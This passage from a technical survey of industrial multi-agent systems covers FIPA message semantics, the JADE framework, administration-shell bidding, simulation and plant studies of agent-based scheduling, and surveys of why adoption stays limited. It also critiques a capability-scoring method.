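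FIPA defines each act by what has to be true before an agent performs it and what the agent can hope to achieve. The simplest is "inform", in which agent *i* tells agent *j* that a statement *φ* is true:

- Precondition: *B*ᵢ*φ* ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼ*φ* ∨ *Uif*ⱼ*φ*)
- Intended effect: *B*ⱼ*φ*

*B*ᵢ*φ* means that *i* believes *φ*. *Bif*ⱼ*φ* means that *j* believes either *φ* or its opposite, and *Uif*ⱼ*φ* means that *j* has an uncertain opinion about *φ*. The precondition therefore requires that *i* believes *φ* and does not think that *j* already has an opinion on it. The intended effect is that *j* also believes *φ*.

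"Propose" is an inform act with a particular statement as its content:

*I*ⱼ *Done*(⟨*i*, *act*⟩, *φ*) ⇒ *I*ᵢ *Done*(⟨*i*, *act*⟩, *φ*)

Here *I* stands for "intends". If *j* intends *i* to perform the action under condition *φ*, then *i* will intend to perform it. In the example, A's agent tells job 2's agent that it will intend to finish job 2 at minute 8 as soon as job 2's agent wants this. By accepting, job 2's agent tells A's agent that it does want this, so A's agent must now adopt the intention. FIPA thus makes a bid binding without a separate rule about contracts.

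Some FIPA definitions are weaker than a factory engineer might expect. A "cancel" message tells a machine agent only that the sender no longer intends the action to happen, so a drill may keep running. The sender has to request a stop separately, and the machine agent may ignore that request. An agent can also ask another to act as soon as a condition becomes true, but FIPA sets no limit on the delay, so such a request is unsuitable for an emergency stop.

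FIPA's request protocol allows an agent to reply "not understood" at any point. FIPA warns that this reply may end the conversation and void any commitments made in it. If an agent sent this reply after A had accepted a job and started drilling, the two companies' agents could disagree about whether A still had a contract.

FIPA advises developers to use its messages within a protocol such as the contract net. Without a protocol, each agent would have to work out a suitable reply from the definitions of belief and intention alone, which FIPA calls "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

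### Finding other agents

A FIPA platform provides two directories. The agent management system lists the names and addresses of the agents on the platform, like the white pages of a telephone book. The directory facilitator lists agents by the services they offer, like the yellow pages.

If the factory buys a third drilling machine, C, the machine's agent registers its name with the management system and the service "drilling" with the directory facilitator. When the next job arrives, the job's agent looks up "drilling", finds A, B and C, and sends all three a call for proposals, without anyone having to change its program. But if C's developers register the service as "hole-making", the search will miss it unless the companies have agreed on a common list of services.

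### JADE as the common implementation

Most developers who use FIPA's specifications use JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, instead of programming the specifications from scratch. Telecom Italia and the University of Parma started JADE in 1998. FIPA needed a working implementation to make sure that its technical decisions did not contradict each other. JADE became open source in February 2000.

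The European project Agentcities then connected agent platforms around the world. By the end of the project, the network had more than 160 registered containers, the programs in which agents run, and more than 75% of the active platforms used JADE. Bergenti and colleagues report that people often checked whether other software complied with FIPA by testing whether it worked with JADE. By August 2019, the database Scopus listed more than 1,100 computer science papers that mentioned both "JADE" and "agent".

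In JADE, a platform consists of one or more containers, usually on different computers. A main container manages the platform, and the others register with it. The agents can make decisions as equals, but they still depend on this central component. For production to continue when any single computer fails, the factory has to plan for the loss of the main container.

Each agent carries out its tasks as "behaviours", one at a time. JADE never interrupts a behaviour to run another. This keeps programs simple, because two behaviours cannot change the same data at once. However, a slow behaviour delays all the others. If A's agent spends three seconds calculating a bid, a message that arrives in the meantime may wait up to three seconds.

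JADE's future is uncertain. According to its project page, the original team can no longer work on it, and the current contributors are two French academics. EnFlexIT maintains a separate version, 4.6.1, and distributes it through Maven Central, a widely used repository of Java software. By the criteria in Part 2 of VDI/VDE 2653, JADE would do very well on testing and compliance with standards but less well on maintenance. A company planning to run a production line for fifteen years should consider whether it could maintain the code itself.

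### Can anyone check what an agent believes?

Suppose machine B's agent offers to finish job 2 at minute 7, although it has calculated that drilling takes 12 minutes. This violates the FIPA standard, because a sender has to believe what it tells others, and B's agent does not intend to finish at minute 7. But job 2's agent receives only a well-formed proposal. Proving the violation would require inspecting the beliefs of B's agent, and under the VDI/VDE definition, an agent's internal state is inaccessible from outside. If B's agent is a few lines of PLC code, it may also be unclear which variable counts as a belief.

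FIPA admits that it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal definitions. It responds by limiting what a message can achieve. An inform message entitles the receiver to assume that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it too, but whether the receiver believes it depends on how far it trusts the sender. The definitions can also guide developers who have access to the code. These developers can check, for example, that a machine agent never offers an earlier finish time than it has calculated, but this doesn't help a factory that buys a closed program from another company.

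Paurobally and colleagues answer the objection by simplifying the definitions. They remove the condition that the sender should not repeat something the receiver already knows, because they consider it a convention of human conversation. They also separate the delivery of a message from its sincerity. For a message *m* from sender *s* to receiver *r*, they propose this rule:

*I*ₛ *done*(*s*.*m*) ↔ [*s*.*m*] *B*ᵣ *done*(*s*.*m*)

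The left side means that the sender intends to send the message, and the right side means that after it is sent, the receiver believes that it was sent. Paurobally and colleagues argue that such a rule could be verified if the logic refers to actual states of the machines. An engineer could, for example, compare the sender's outgoing messages with the receiver's records. Sincerity and trust become separate assumptions, which shows what the proofs depend on. But B's dishonest bid would still pass the test, because the message did arrive.

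Another approach defines messages by the commitments they create. When B proposes to finish at minute 7, it commits to finishing job 2's hole by then if job 2's agent accepts. Anyone with a log of the messages and the machine's finish time can check whether B kept its commitment. Paurobally and colleagues object that this approach concentrates on making and fulfilling agreements, tends to need a central institution, and discourages exchanges in which agents simply share what they know.

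Those drawbacks matter less for bids in a factory, because an offer of machine time is already an agreement and most factories already keep central production records. The log would show that B finished five minutes late. It would not prove that B was dishonest, since an unusually hard casting could have caused the delay, but a factory can penalize lateness without knowing the reason. Beliefs are a more natural way to define a warning such as "the spindle is getting hot", because the sender isn't promising anything.

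In practice, many developers avoid the question of what FIPA messages mean. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE does not explicitly take this meaning into account. The add-on can detect some formal errors, such as an inform message that contains an action instead of a statement. Without the add-on, a JADE agent can send a proposal it does not intend to honour, and the meaning of "propose" depends on how the receiving program handles the message.

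### Bidding between administration shells

The contract net returned to German industrial standards through Industry 4.0, the country's programme for networked production. The programme's central idea is that every asset, such as a machine, workpiece or piece of software, should have an Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital description divided into sections called submodels. Machine A's shell might contain its serial number, its manual, the largest hole it can drill and its current condition. The International Electrotechnical Commission standardised the structure of these shells in IEC 63278-1, published in 2023.

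A shell can be a file that companies exchange, or a server that other programs can query. Neither would bid for a job on its own initiative. To do that, a shell needs software that can contact other shells and make decisions, and a language it shares with them.

In a 2018 discussion paper, a German working group proposed a language, covering its vocabulary, message structure and interaction protocols. VDI/VDE turned these ideas into guideline 2193. Part 1 covers message structure, and Part 2 covers an interaction protocol for bidding. Drafts appeared in 2019 and the final versions in 2020.

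The bidding procedure is essentially the contract net, but the shells of job 2 and the two machines replace their agents. The main improvement is that offers can refer to properties with standardised definitions in the submodels. If both companies use the same definition of drilling time, including its unit, they will not confuse minutes with seconds, as they could with a FIPA message.

Vogel-Heuser, Seitz and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent systems to enable Industry 4.0* that agents are particularly well suited to representing Industry 4.0 components because they can use the necessary languages and organise themselves. Part 4 of VDI/VDE 2653 includes patterns for administration shells and proposes an agent-based architecture for Industry 4.0. Cruz Salazar treats the administration shell as a digital twin and links it to the resource agent.

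### Did standards make agents more uniform than twins?

Reinpold and colleagues suggest that shared tools and standards made agent systems more uniform than digital twins. JADE's popularity gives the claim some support, because developers who use it get the same message format, directories and way of programming behaviours. The dates of the standards are also consistent with the claim. FIPA completed its main message specifications in 2002, while an international standard on the structure of administration shells for digital twins did not appear until 2023.

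The designs of agent systems are much less uniform. VDI/VDE found the differences in terminology "problematic" when it analysed existing systems for Part 4. In Cruz Salazar's comparison of 16 systems, agents that act as resource agents have names such as "plant agent", "control agent", "executive agent" and "dispatcher". He argues that the systems share common functions under different names, and his comparison supports this for resource agents. But seven of the 16 systems have no communication agent, and three have no agent management system.

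Some of the similarity he found may also have arisen because researchers who work together are likely to build similar systems, even without a guideline. Several of the systems came from Vogel-Heuser's group in Munich, and she chaired the VDI/VDE working group on agents.

Developers who follow standards for messages and directories can still choose what their agents do. A FIPA message can carry a bid, a fault report or a temperature reading, so two JADE systems may have little in common beyond how they communicate. To test whether the standards make agent systems more alike, researchers would need to compare systems that use FIPA or JADE with similar ones that do not, and check whether the first group varies less in purposes and capabilities. Until then, the claim is well supported for how agents communicate but only plausible for the rest of their design.

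## Performance tests and use in factories

Standards let agents from different companies bid for the same job, but a factory's owner also needs evidence that agents will run the plant better than the software they replace. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulations and laboratory cells, because few companies will risk production on an experiment.

### Choosing what to measure

*Benchmarking flexible job-shop scheduling and control systems* (Trentesaux, Pach and colleagues, 2013) lists the usual indicators, which include makespan, tardiness (how long after its due date a job finishes), lead time, waiting time in queues and utilisation (the share of available machine time spent on processing). Many tests also report throughput.

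The table shows four of these indicators for schedules in the two-machine factory, with job 1 again due at minute 4 and job 2 at minute 8.

| Schedule | Makespan | Total tardiness | Average lead time | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both jobs on A, job 1 first | 8 minutes | 0 minutes | 6 minutes | 50% |
| Job 1 on A, job 2 on B | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 67% |
| Job 1 on B, job 2 on A | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4.5 minutes | 90% |

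Utilisation is the easiest figure to misread. The 12-minute schedule has higher utilisation than the 8-minute one only because B takes 12 minutes to drill a hole that A could drill in 4.

Researchers measure recovery by running the same orders with and without a disturbance and comparing the results. When A's spindle stalled, for example, the makespan rose by 140% if job 2 waited for the repair and by 240% if it queued for B. Trentesaux and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, but they know of no effective way to quantify robustness in general, so they instead give a control system up to two stars for each type of disturbance.

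In a simulation, researchers can test two control methods on the same orders and breakdowns, and repeat the test as often as they like. A laboratory cell adds physical delays, such as vehicles queuing at a junction. A plant trial is the most realistic test but the hardest to interpret, because a plant cannot repeat a week under identical conditions. If output rises after a company installs agents, the cause may be new machines or an easier mix of products.

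### Toy trucks and a daily plan

*Agent-Based Self-Organization versus Central Production Planning* (Munkelt and Krockert, 2018) compares the two approaches in a simulated factory that makes wooden dump trucks and racing trucks. The factory has two cutting machines, two assembly units and a single drill, which is the bottleneck. Each toy needs 20 operations. Orders arrived at random, and processing times varied randomly around their planned values. Each run covered two weeks of round-the-clock production, and the results exclude the first 48 hours, while the factory was filling up.

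The central program followed the methods of commercial planning software. It scheduled each order backwards from its due date, so that work would start as late as possible, and then fitted the operations to machine capacity. Orders with the least slack (spare time before the due date) came first. The program made a new plan every 24 hours.

In the agent version, every order and every material had its own agent, and these agents obtained machine time through a form of contract net. Machine agents put the operations with the least slack first. A more urgent operation could push a less urgent one out of the queue, and the agents of the displaced operation then had to look for another slot. Machine agents rejected work that could not start within 60 minutes and instructed the requesting agents to try again 45 minutes later.

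| | Central planning | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Average of 72 hours to delivery, times vary by 20%** | | |
| Delivered on time | 100% | 100% |
| Average lead time | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| **Average of 48 hours to delivery, times vary by 20%** | | |
| Delivered on time | 14% | 100% |
| Toys finished | 385 | 423 |
| Earliest delivery | 5 h 20 min early | 24 h 4 min early |
| Latest delivery | 6 h 25 min late | 7 min early |
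| **Same, times vary by 40%** | | |
| Delivered on time | 0% | 94% |

With generous delivery times, both methods met every due date, and the central plan needed half the lead time. With shorter delivery times, the central plan failed badly. (The text of the paper puts the agents' lead at 41 toys, but the figures for the two products add up to 38.)

Munkelt and Krockert attribute the failure to the delay before new orders enter the plan. The agents dealt with an order as soon as it arrived, whereas the central program did not include it until the next planning run. This can't be the whole explanation, because an order due in 48 hours that waits a full day for the next run still has 24 hours left, and the toys took only about four hours to make. Planning every 8 hours also did not improve punctuality.

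The settings of the central program may have mattered more. In the first test, each run of the program included orders up to 32 hours ahead. In the second, it included only those up to 24 hours ahead, and the runs were also 24 hours apart. If the limit applied to due dates, an order due in 25 hours had to wait for the next run, which left one hour for four hours of work. The backlog would then have delayed later orders too. The failure of planning every 8 hours counts against this explanation, unless the researchers also shortened the look-ahead in that case. They changed both the delivery times and the look-ahead between the two tests, so the results cannot separate the effects.

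Starting work as late as possible also leaves no margin when an operation takes 20% longer than planned. The worst delay was under six and a half hours, so a planner who aimed to finish half a day before the promised date might have avoided most of the late deliveries, but would have held some extra stock. The agents had plenty of margin because they finished toys up to a day early, but the percentage of on-time deliveries does not include the cost of storing those toys.

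The rule for releasing orders to production can influence a result as much as the method of assigning them to machines. *Coupling order release methods with autonomous control methods* (Grundstein, Schukraft and colleagues, 2015) reports this from simulations in which the performance of decentralised control differed considerably depending on the release rule.

The toy-truck study would have been much more informative if it had tested a third method. Both methods it compared favoured the orders with least slack, so the researchers could have given a central computer live data and had it apply the same rule whenever a machine became free. This would have shown whether the agents' advantage, like that of Shaw's bidding cells, came from fresher data. The researchers also ran each combination of settings only once. A run took about 20 minutes, so repeating the most important comparison 30 times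 would have taken ten hours for each method and shown how much the results varied.

The study shows that agents that react immediately can cope with variation that ruins a badly matched daily plan. It provides little evidence that they outperform a central scheduler that runs every few minutes.

### A car body shop

A system can also combine central optimisation with agents. Zawisza (2018), in *Entwicklung und Integration interdependenter Agentensysteme zur dezentralen Produktionsplanung und -steuerung*, describes such a system for the part of a car factory that welds the bodies. Two lines build three types of body. Both can build type A, but only line 1 can build B and only line 2 can build C. An optimisation program plans the production sequence in advance, and a scheduling agent releases the orders in that sequence unless something goes wrong.

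After a disturbance, the scheduling agent chooses the body type that brings the mix closest to a target of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. Suppose it has released 15 bodies of type A, 3 of B and 2 of C when line 1 requests another order. Releasing an A would change the shares to about 76%, 14% and 10%, which differ from the target by a total of 32 percentage points. Releasing a B would reduce the total to 23, so the agent releases a B.

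A mediator agent then matches bodies with the next sections of the line, taking into account the stations further down the line. For example, if the only later station that can handle type C has broken down, the mediator keeps C bodies out of the section that feeds it, because one stuck body would block everything behind it.

How the scheduling agent responds depends on the length and place of the stoppage:

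- If the station will be running again before a newly released body can reach it, the agent changes nothing.
- If the stoppage will last longer than that, the agent holds back the affected type for the difference. For a 60-minute stoppage at a station 20 minutes from the start of the line, it holds the type back for 40 minutes.
- If parts are missing because a delivery is late, the agent holds back the affected type immediately, for as long as the delay lasts.

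A researcher could therefore make this rule look useless or excellent by choosing which breakdowns to test it with. With frequent ten-minute stoppages far down the line, the agent would release orders exactly as in the fixed sequence. It would depart from that sequence most if there were hour-long stoppages near the start. To avoid an arbitrary choice, the developers based the frequency of breakdowns and the repair times on the real body shop.

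The simulations used one day's actual production programme of about 2,000 orders, and the results for each configuration are averages of several runs. Compared with conventional control, the agents improved output, utilisation and punctual delivery to the paint shop, but adherence to the planned programme and sequence worsened by less than 10%.

That loss may matter more than its size suggests. Car makers often fix the sequence for final assembly days in advance, and suppliers deliver parts such as wiring harnesses in the same order. The simulation ended where the bodies left for the paint shop, so the agents' results did not include any problems that a changed sequence would cause in assembly.

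The agents also needed the length of each stoppage. In the simulation, the agent for each section of line drew the repair time at random when the breakdown began, so the exact duration was available from the start. Zawisza notes that maintenance staff in a plant often estimate the duration from experience, and suggests adding a safety factor to allow for their errors.

The target mix of 30% type B is also too high. According to Zawisza's figures, line 1 builds 400 type B bodies a day and the two lines together build 2,000 bodies, so B makes up only 20% of production. Whenever the scheduling agent takes over, it steers production towards more B than the lines normally build.

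Conventional control is hard to represent fairly in a comparison. Zawisza reports that control-room staff in existing plants often adjust the sequence themselves when something breaks down, so testing against a fixed sequence without these adjustments would make conventional control look worse than it is. The agent system's degree of decentralisation is also debatable, since a single scheduling agent releases all the orders and a single mediator assigns them. The results support adapting the sequence to current events, but a central program could do that too.

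### A benchmark and its users

Each research group tested its agents in its own factory model, so no one can compare the two systems. Shared test problems would solve this, and scheduling researchers have had them since the early 1990s. But Trentesaux and colleagues point out that these problems fix all the data in advance and assume a central controller. They usually leave out limits on transport and storage.

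*Other benchmarks*, a web page of the university in Valenciennes (UPHF), lists control benchmarks proposed by Valckenaers and co-authors in 2006, Mönch in 2007, and Pannequin and co-authors in 2009. Trentesaux and colleagues say researchers used such benchmarks less often than the scheduling problems. Some suited only one type of control or required a particular simulator, and none came with complete data sets.

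A benchmark from 2013 models a real assembly cell at Valenciennes. Up to ten self-propelled shuttles carry plates along a one-way monorail, and machines mount small components on the plates to form letters. Customers order the words BELT, AIP and LATE, and each letter is a job. The data include every processing time and the travel time between neighbouring points on the track.

Researchers first run a version in which they know everything in advance. They can then add disturbances, such as cancelled orders or a letter that fails inspection and needs a minute of manual repair. They must use the same algorithms in both stages, so they cannot tune one program for efficiency and another for robustness. Some scenarios disturb the control system itself, which the Porto experiment did not do.

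The benchmark has been used, but apparently not by many people outside the group that created it. UPHF's list of publications based on it includes four journal papers from 2014, all co-authored by Trentesaux. Munkelt and Krockert invented their own toy factory five years after the benchmark appeared. The body shop's developers deliberately chose real plant data over an abstract test problem, which is reasonable if the aim is to convince that plant's owner but does not help anyone else choose between agent systems.

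### ProVis.Agent at the Mercedes plant in Bremen

Industrial use continued after DaimlerChrysler's cylinder head project. In 2005, the company's Bremen plant ordered a new monitoring and control system for the next Mercedes C-Class, due to go into production in 2007. Jacke, Sauer and Sutschet describe the system in *ProVis.Agent*. Jacke worked for DaimlerChrysler, and the other two worked for the Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe that developed it.

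ProVis.Agent connects the control rooms of the body, paint and assembly shops with the machinery. Each shop has about 150 PLCs, and about 900 client computers use the system. At busy times such as shift changes, it has to process several hundred signals a second.

The agents run on JADE and divide this work by function. An input/output agent translates between the communication protocols of old and new machines, so the rest of the software receives all signals in the same form. Other agents handle alarms, working hours and statistics. An archive agent stores production data, and an operating agent collects the information a person needs before changing something, such as the working hours of several sections at once. None of these agents represents a machine or workpiece or bids for jobs.

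The system also helps people decide how to respond to a disturbance. The institute built a simulator that calculates the output of the next three to five shifts from current breakdowns and buffer contents. A software agent connects the simulator to the monitoring system. In Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production*, Sauer explains that the system works out what the control-room worker has to do to reach the output target. It might suggest postponing a break, moving workers to another part of the line or changing the sequence of the cars. The worker then has to make the change. Jacke and colleagues say that operators must always be able to judge the consequences of their actions.

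The agents therefore decided how to process and distribute information, leaving people to decide how the factory should respond to it. The cylinder-head line, whose agents chose the machines themselves, was running years before ProVis.Agent, although Manufacturing Management calls ProVis.Agent the world's first agent-based production control system. Jacke and colleagues cite that line and claim only that ProVis.Agent is the first agent-based system for monitoring and control across distributed equipment.

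They chose agents mainly to connect programs from different vendors. The previous version, ProVis.NT, already monitored the plant without agents, and the new agents took over its functions. The institute later linked the Bremen press shop's cameras, driverless vehicles, inventory system and order management to the control room in the same way. Sauer mentions "software agents or services" as ways to interlink such components, so he did not regard agents as the only option.

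ProVis.Agent is good evidence that agent software can handle a large car plant's data traffic. Its developers published no comparison of output before and after installation, and the change to a new car model at the same time would have made such a comparison hard to interpret.

### Inspecting the Volkswagen T-Roc

*Industrial Agents as a Key Enabler Technology Towards Smart, Digital and Sustainable*, a keynote lecture by Leitão (2025), describes a later installation with far more agents, used for quality control of the Volkswagen T-Roc. Four of the agents represented inspection stations, one represented the car model, and more than 200,000 represented individual cars.

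A car's agent looked for anomalies across the results from several stations. A station's agent checked whether its measurements were drifting, which could indicate a change in the production process. Higher-level agents grouped similar cars and kept the other agents' settings up to date.

Leitão reports more than a year of operation without a breakdown or any need for maintenance. He says about 10% fewer cars needed alignment, inspection time fell by about half, and production costs caused by unnecessary alignment fell by about 15%. He does not describe the control group or baseline behind these figures. An agent's mistakes also do limited harm in this task, because a false alarm leads to an extra check and does not stop the line.

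Like the Bremen agents, these agents analyse data and leave scheduling and routing to other systems. Specialists also see monitoring as one of the safest uses of agents. In Leitão and Karnouskos's *A Survey on Factors that Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance*, respondents from industry, small firms and research centres considered monitoring and simulation the most promising applications.

### Why adoption has stayed limited

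That survey is the largest of three sources on why few factories use agents. Leitão and Karnouskos collected 118 responses through an IEEE committee on industrial agents and related conferences and mailing lists. Half of the respondents worked at universities and a third in companies. More than 80% had at least four years of experience with agents, so the survey mostly records supporters' views on what limits the use of agents.

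In *Agent-based manufacturing* (2023), Pulikottil, Estrada-Jimenez and colleagues drew up a list of agents' strengths and weaknesses from the literature and their own discussions, then checked it against the answers of ten people outside agent research. All ten came from European manufacturers, and three were chief executives. Since the researchers expected them to know little about agents, they asked about machines, software and staff instead. Leitão, who has decades of experience in the field, added a list of obstacles in a 2025 keynote but presented no new data.

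A company pays for a multi-agent system at the start but often benefits only when it later reconfigures the plant, as with DaimlerChrysler's cylinder-head line. In a survey by Leitão and Karnouskos, between 50% and 75% of respondents agreed that each of seven aspects of cost affected acceptance. Among managers, 89% named maintenance and long-term support, and 56% named hardware.

Supporters reply that agents can pay for themselves without a reconfiguration, and the T-Roc figures are the best example. But 61% of managers said that short- and medium-term returns affected acceptance, and a company can't calculate those returns from another plant's percentages without knowing the baseline. In the survey, 28% of respondents from industry believed agents had already proved their business benefit in the real world.

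Leitão still lists as an open question how to ensure that interacting agents produce only desired behaviour. *A Manufacturing Scheduling Complexity Framework and Agent-Based Comparison of Centralized and Distributed* (2021) names a related drawback, the short-sightedness of autonomous agents. It also names long computing times and inflexibility as drawbacks of central control.

One response is to prove the most important properties, as Bussmann and Schild did for deadlocks between machines. Another is to avoid using agents for tasks with hard deadlines. Experts disagree about how far this restriction should go. In the survey by Leitão and Karnouskos, 69% of engineers and developers thought agents could succeed in real-time control, but only 23% of researchers did. Leitão counts real-time control among the unsuitable applications that have damaged the reputation of agents.

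Pulikottil and colleagues found that in most of the companies, the person who installed and changed machines had little or no programming skill. Leitão thinks agents take longer to learn than other technologies. The cost of training seems a smaller worry, since only 45% to 55% of the engineers, researchers and managers in the earlier survey thought it affected acceptance.

Leitão and Karnouskos recommend selling agents as "black boxes" that hide their complexity from users. They also suggest showing the agents' reasoning so that plant operators can follow it. A supplier can do both by hiding the program code and giving the reason for each decision, for example that a job went to machine B because machine A had three jobs waiting. The plant will still need someone who can repair the system when that explanation is wrong.

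**Integration.** Almost all the companies that Pulikottil and colleagues questioned relied mainly on PLCs, and few used high-level languages such as Java on the shop floor. Research prototypes, by contrast, often run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. The survey is good evidence that integration is an obstacle, because the respondents described their own equipment and had no stake in agents.

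In Bremen, by contrast, easier integration was the reason for using agents, and the input/output agent connected old and new PLCs. The difference is probably due to the effort integration takes. The institute had almost 30 years of experience with monitoring systems for car and steel plants and could build translators for each protocol. A small manufacturer would have to buy them.

Pulikottil and colleagues call the bias towards centralised control a significant threat to the acceptance of agents. This is their own analysis, and their survey does not confirm it. None of the companies surveyed was familiar with agent-based systems, so they could hardly have rejected them out of distrust of decentralised decisions. Ignorance of the technology may be a simpler explanation for why small and medium-sized manufacturers do not use agents.

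People who do know agents have more specific doubts. In the survey by Leitão and Karnouskos, 72% of managers said that confidence in the technology had to increase. The same share of managers considered agents mature enough for productive use, compared with only 55% of engineers and developers. This difference suggests that conservative managers are not the only obstacle.

Leitão partly blames the field itself for overselling agents and applying them where they do not fit. On this view, distrust is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and better demonstrations would reduce it. These would need agents that choose machines or change schedules in a working plant, alongside a well-tuned central scheduler. The installations in Bremen and at Volkswagen cannot serve as such demonstrations because their agents mostly observe and advise.

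## How surveys counted purposes and capabilities

DaimlerChrysler used agents to choose machines on its cylinder-head line and to pass information to people at its Bremen plant. Single installations like these are not enough to establish what engineers usually build agents for. To find out, Reinpold and colleagues read many published applications and recorded the purposes and capabilities of each. They did the same for digital twins to compare the two. In May 2026, Henkel and colleagues applied the same categories to agents built on foundation models. Developers train foundation models, such as large language models, on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks.

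### From 3,063 records to 59 applications

Reinpold and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, on 15 June 2023. A record had to mention agents or digital twins in its title, abstract or keywords, together with words for industry, automation and a practical application. They accepted publications in English and German from 2011 onwards, because Industry 4.0 was introduced at the Hanover trade fair that year. This start date excludes most of the systems that made the field well known, including Shaw and Whinston's bidding cells, YAMS, Production 2000+ and the Porto experiment.

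The search found 3,063 records, and a citation threshold removed about 1,500 of them before the titles were screened. Publications from 2022 and 2023 needed no citations. Those from 2021 needed one, and the minimum rose by one for each earlier year to five for 2017, with ten required for anything older.

Reviewers screened the remaining 1,560 records in three rounds, dropping 981 after reading the title, 344 after the abstract and keywords, and 90 after the full text. To be included, a publication had to focus on agents or digital twins, deal with automated industrial production, and describe an actual implementation in enough detail. Reinpold and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers because people can propose a concept whether or not it would work in a factory. In the first two rounds, the reviewers could not see the authors, journal or citation count.

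This left 145 reports: 58 on agents, 86 on digital twins and one on both, which the reviewers analysed twice. The results for agents are therefore based on 59 analyses.

### Yes-or-no coding

For each application, a reviewer read the description of the implementation and marked each capability as present or absent. Reviewers did not count claims in a paper's introduction. They also ignored how much detail a paper gave, so one sentence about learning counted as much as ten pages on a learning algorithm.

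The rates for six capabilities show how differently engineers use agents and twins. Context awareness here means that a system detects and accounts for changes in its surroundings.

| Capability | Agents | Digital twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context awareness | 70% | 18% |
| Coordination | 67% | 8% |
| Condition monitoring | 41% | 68% |
| Simulation | 18% | 71% |
| Visualisation | 16% | 55% |
| Prediction | 15% | 41% |

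Of the 59 agent applications, 25 (42%) used negotiation, 17 interacted with people, 9 were proactive and only 4 could handle uncertainty, such as missing or contradictory information.

Most applications had a single purpose. The reviewers assigned more than one only in the few cases where a paper explicitly named several, so they counted about 62 purposes across the 59 applications. Planning was the most common, with 21. Scheduling and control had nine each, dispatching and diagnosis eight each, monitoring five and process optimisation two. No agent application had user assistance or virtual commissioning as its purpose.

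Reinpold and colleagues also placed each application in RAMI 4.0, a German reference model that sorts industrial software by layer, from the physical asset up to the business, and by level, from the product up to the connected world. They found that 94% of the agent applications involved functions at the level of a single station. This agrees with other evidence that agents usually work close to the machines but do not run on the controllers.

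These rates describe publications rather than factories. The 200,000 agents that inspected the T-Roc would count as one application, as would two agents in a laboratory. The sample of 59 applications is also small. If it were random, the 42% figure for negotiation would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The difference between nine scheduling systems and eight dispatching systems is not statistically significant.

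### The property score

To compare broad properties, Reinpold and colleagues combined the capabilities into four scores, for sociability, autonomy, intelligence and fidelity. Each capability that contributes to a property has a weight from 1 to 5, called its complexity degree. The harder the capability is to build, the higher its weight. The score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of capability *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the application has that capability and 0 if it does not. An application with every relevant capability scores 100%.

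A system that Merdan and co-authors described in 2011 shows how this works. For sociability, six capabilities count:

| Capability | Weight | Merdan (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction with external systems | 1 | Yes |
| Interaction with people | 1 | No |
| Interaction with systems of the same type | 1 | Yes |
| Coordination | 2 | Yes |
| Cooperation | 3 | Yes |
| Negotiation | 3 | Yes |
| **Points** | **11** | **10** |

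The score is 10/11, or 91%. The ability to talk to people would have added only one point. Without negotiation, the score would have been three points lower, at 7/11, or 64%.

The table for autonomy includes a second system from the same year, by Khalgui and co-authors.

| Capability | Weight | Merdan (2011) | Khalgui (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encapsulation | 1 | Yes | No |
| Interaction with external systems | 1 | Yes | Yes |
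| Reactivity and control of external systems | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Decision making | 3 | No | No |
| Mobility (moving to another computer while running) | 3 | No | No |
| Proactivity | 4 | No | No |
| Flexibility | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptability | 4 | No | Yes |
| Robustness | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| **Points** | **26** | **12** | **15** |

Merdan's system scores 12/26 (46%) and Khalgui's scores 15/26 (58%). Their capabilities are the same except that only Merdan's system is encapsulated and only Khalgui's is adaptable, so the ranking depends entirely on which of these two capabilities has more weight.

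| Weights | Merdan (2011) | Khalgui (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 12/26 = 46% | 15/26 = 58% |
| All equal | 5/9 = 56% | 5/9 = 56% |
| Reversed (5 minus the published weight) | 13/19 = 68% | 10/19 = 53% |

Reinpold and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to basic capabilities would change the results. One reason to do so, which they give themselves, is that a system without encapsulation is not autonomous, however advanced its other capabilities are. They defend their weights by pointing to established scales, such as the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which rank systems higher when they can do more difficult things.

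But on most scales of levels, a system has to meet the requirements of the lower levels before it can reach a higher one, whereas in a weighted sum, advanced capabilities can make up for missing basic ones. Reinpold and colleagues say they designed the score to avoid rating a system as highly autonomous when it lacks basic capabilities. The score does not prevent this. Khalgui's system has neither encapsulation nor decision making, but it still scores well above the median of 42% for agents. A minimum requirement would solve the problem, such as a rule that a system without encapsulation scores zero for autonomy.

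The intelligence and sociability scores also overlap, so high scores for both are not independent findings. The six sociability capabilities account for 21 of the 63 possible intelligence points, and for 18 of the 27 that Merdan's system received.

The weights matter much less when we compare agents with twins as groups. For autonomy, the average agent application had more of the capabilities at every degree of complexity:

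| Weight of the capabilities | Agents | Digital twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 36% |
| 2 | 79% | 32% |
| 3 | 39% | 11% |
| 4 | 33% | 8% |

Agents would have higher average scores than twins for autonomy and sociability under any weights that treat capabilities of the same degree alike. This is not quite true for intelligence, because twins are ahead in condition monitoring, the simplest capability on that list. The score can therefore show that agents are more autonomous and sociable than twins, but it is a poor way to rank individual agent systems.

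### What the search left out

The search excluded any record that contained one of several words, presumably to keep out other fields. Excluding "health", "city" and "home" makes sense, but the list also included "human" and "vehicle", which are common in papers about factories. The search would have missed a paper on agents that help a human operator if its abstract used the word "human". It would also have missed one that mentioned driverless vehicles carrying workpieces, although transport is a typical task for agents. The survey therefore tends to underestimate how often agents assist people.

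The effect of the citation threshold is harder to predict. It excluded a paper from 2016 with nine citations but not one from 2017 with five. Reinpold and colleagues wanted to concentrate on recent work while keeping influential older papers, and about two-fifths of the agent applications date from 2011 to 2016. However, citations measure attention from other researchers, and a factory engineer's account of a working system may attract fewer of them than a new architecture from a well-known laboratory.

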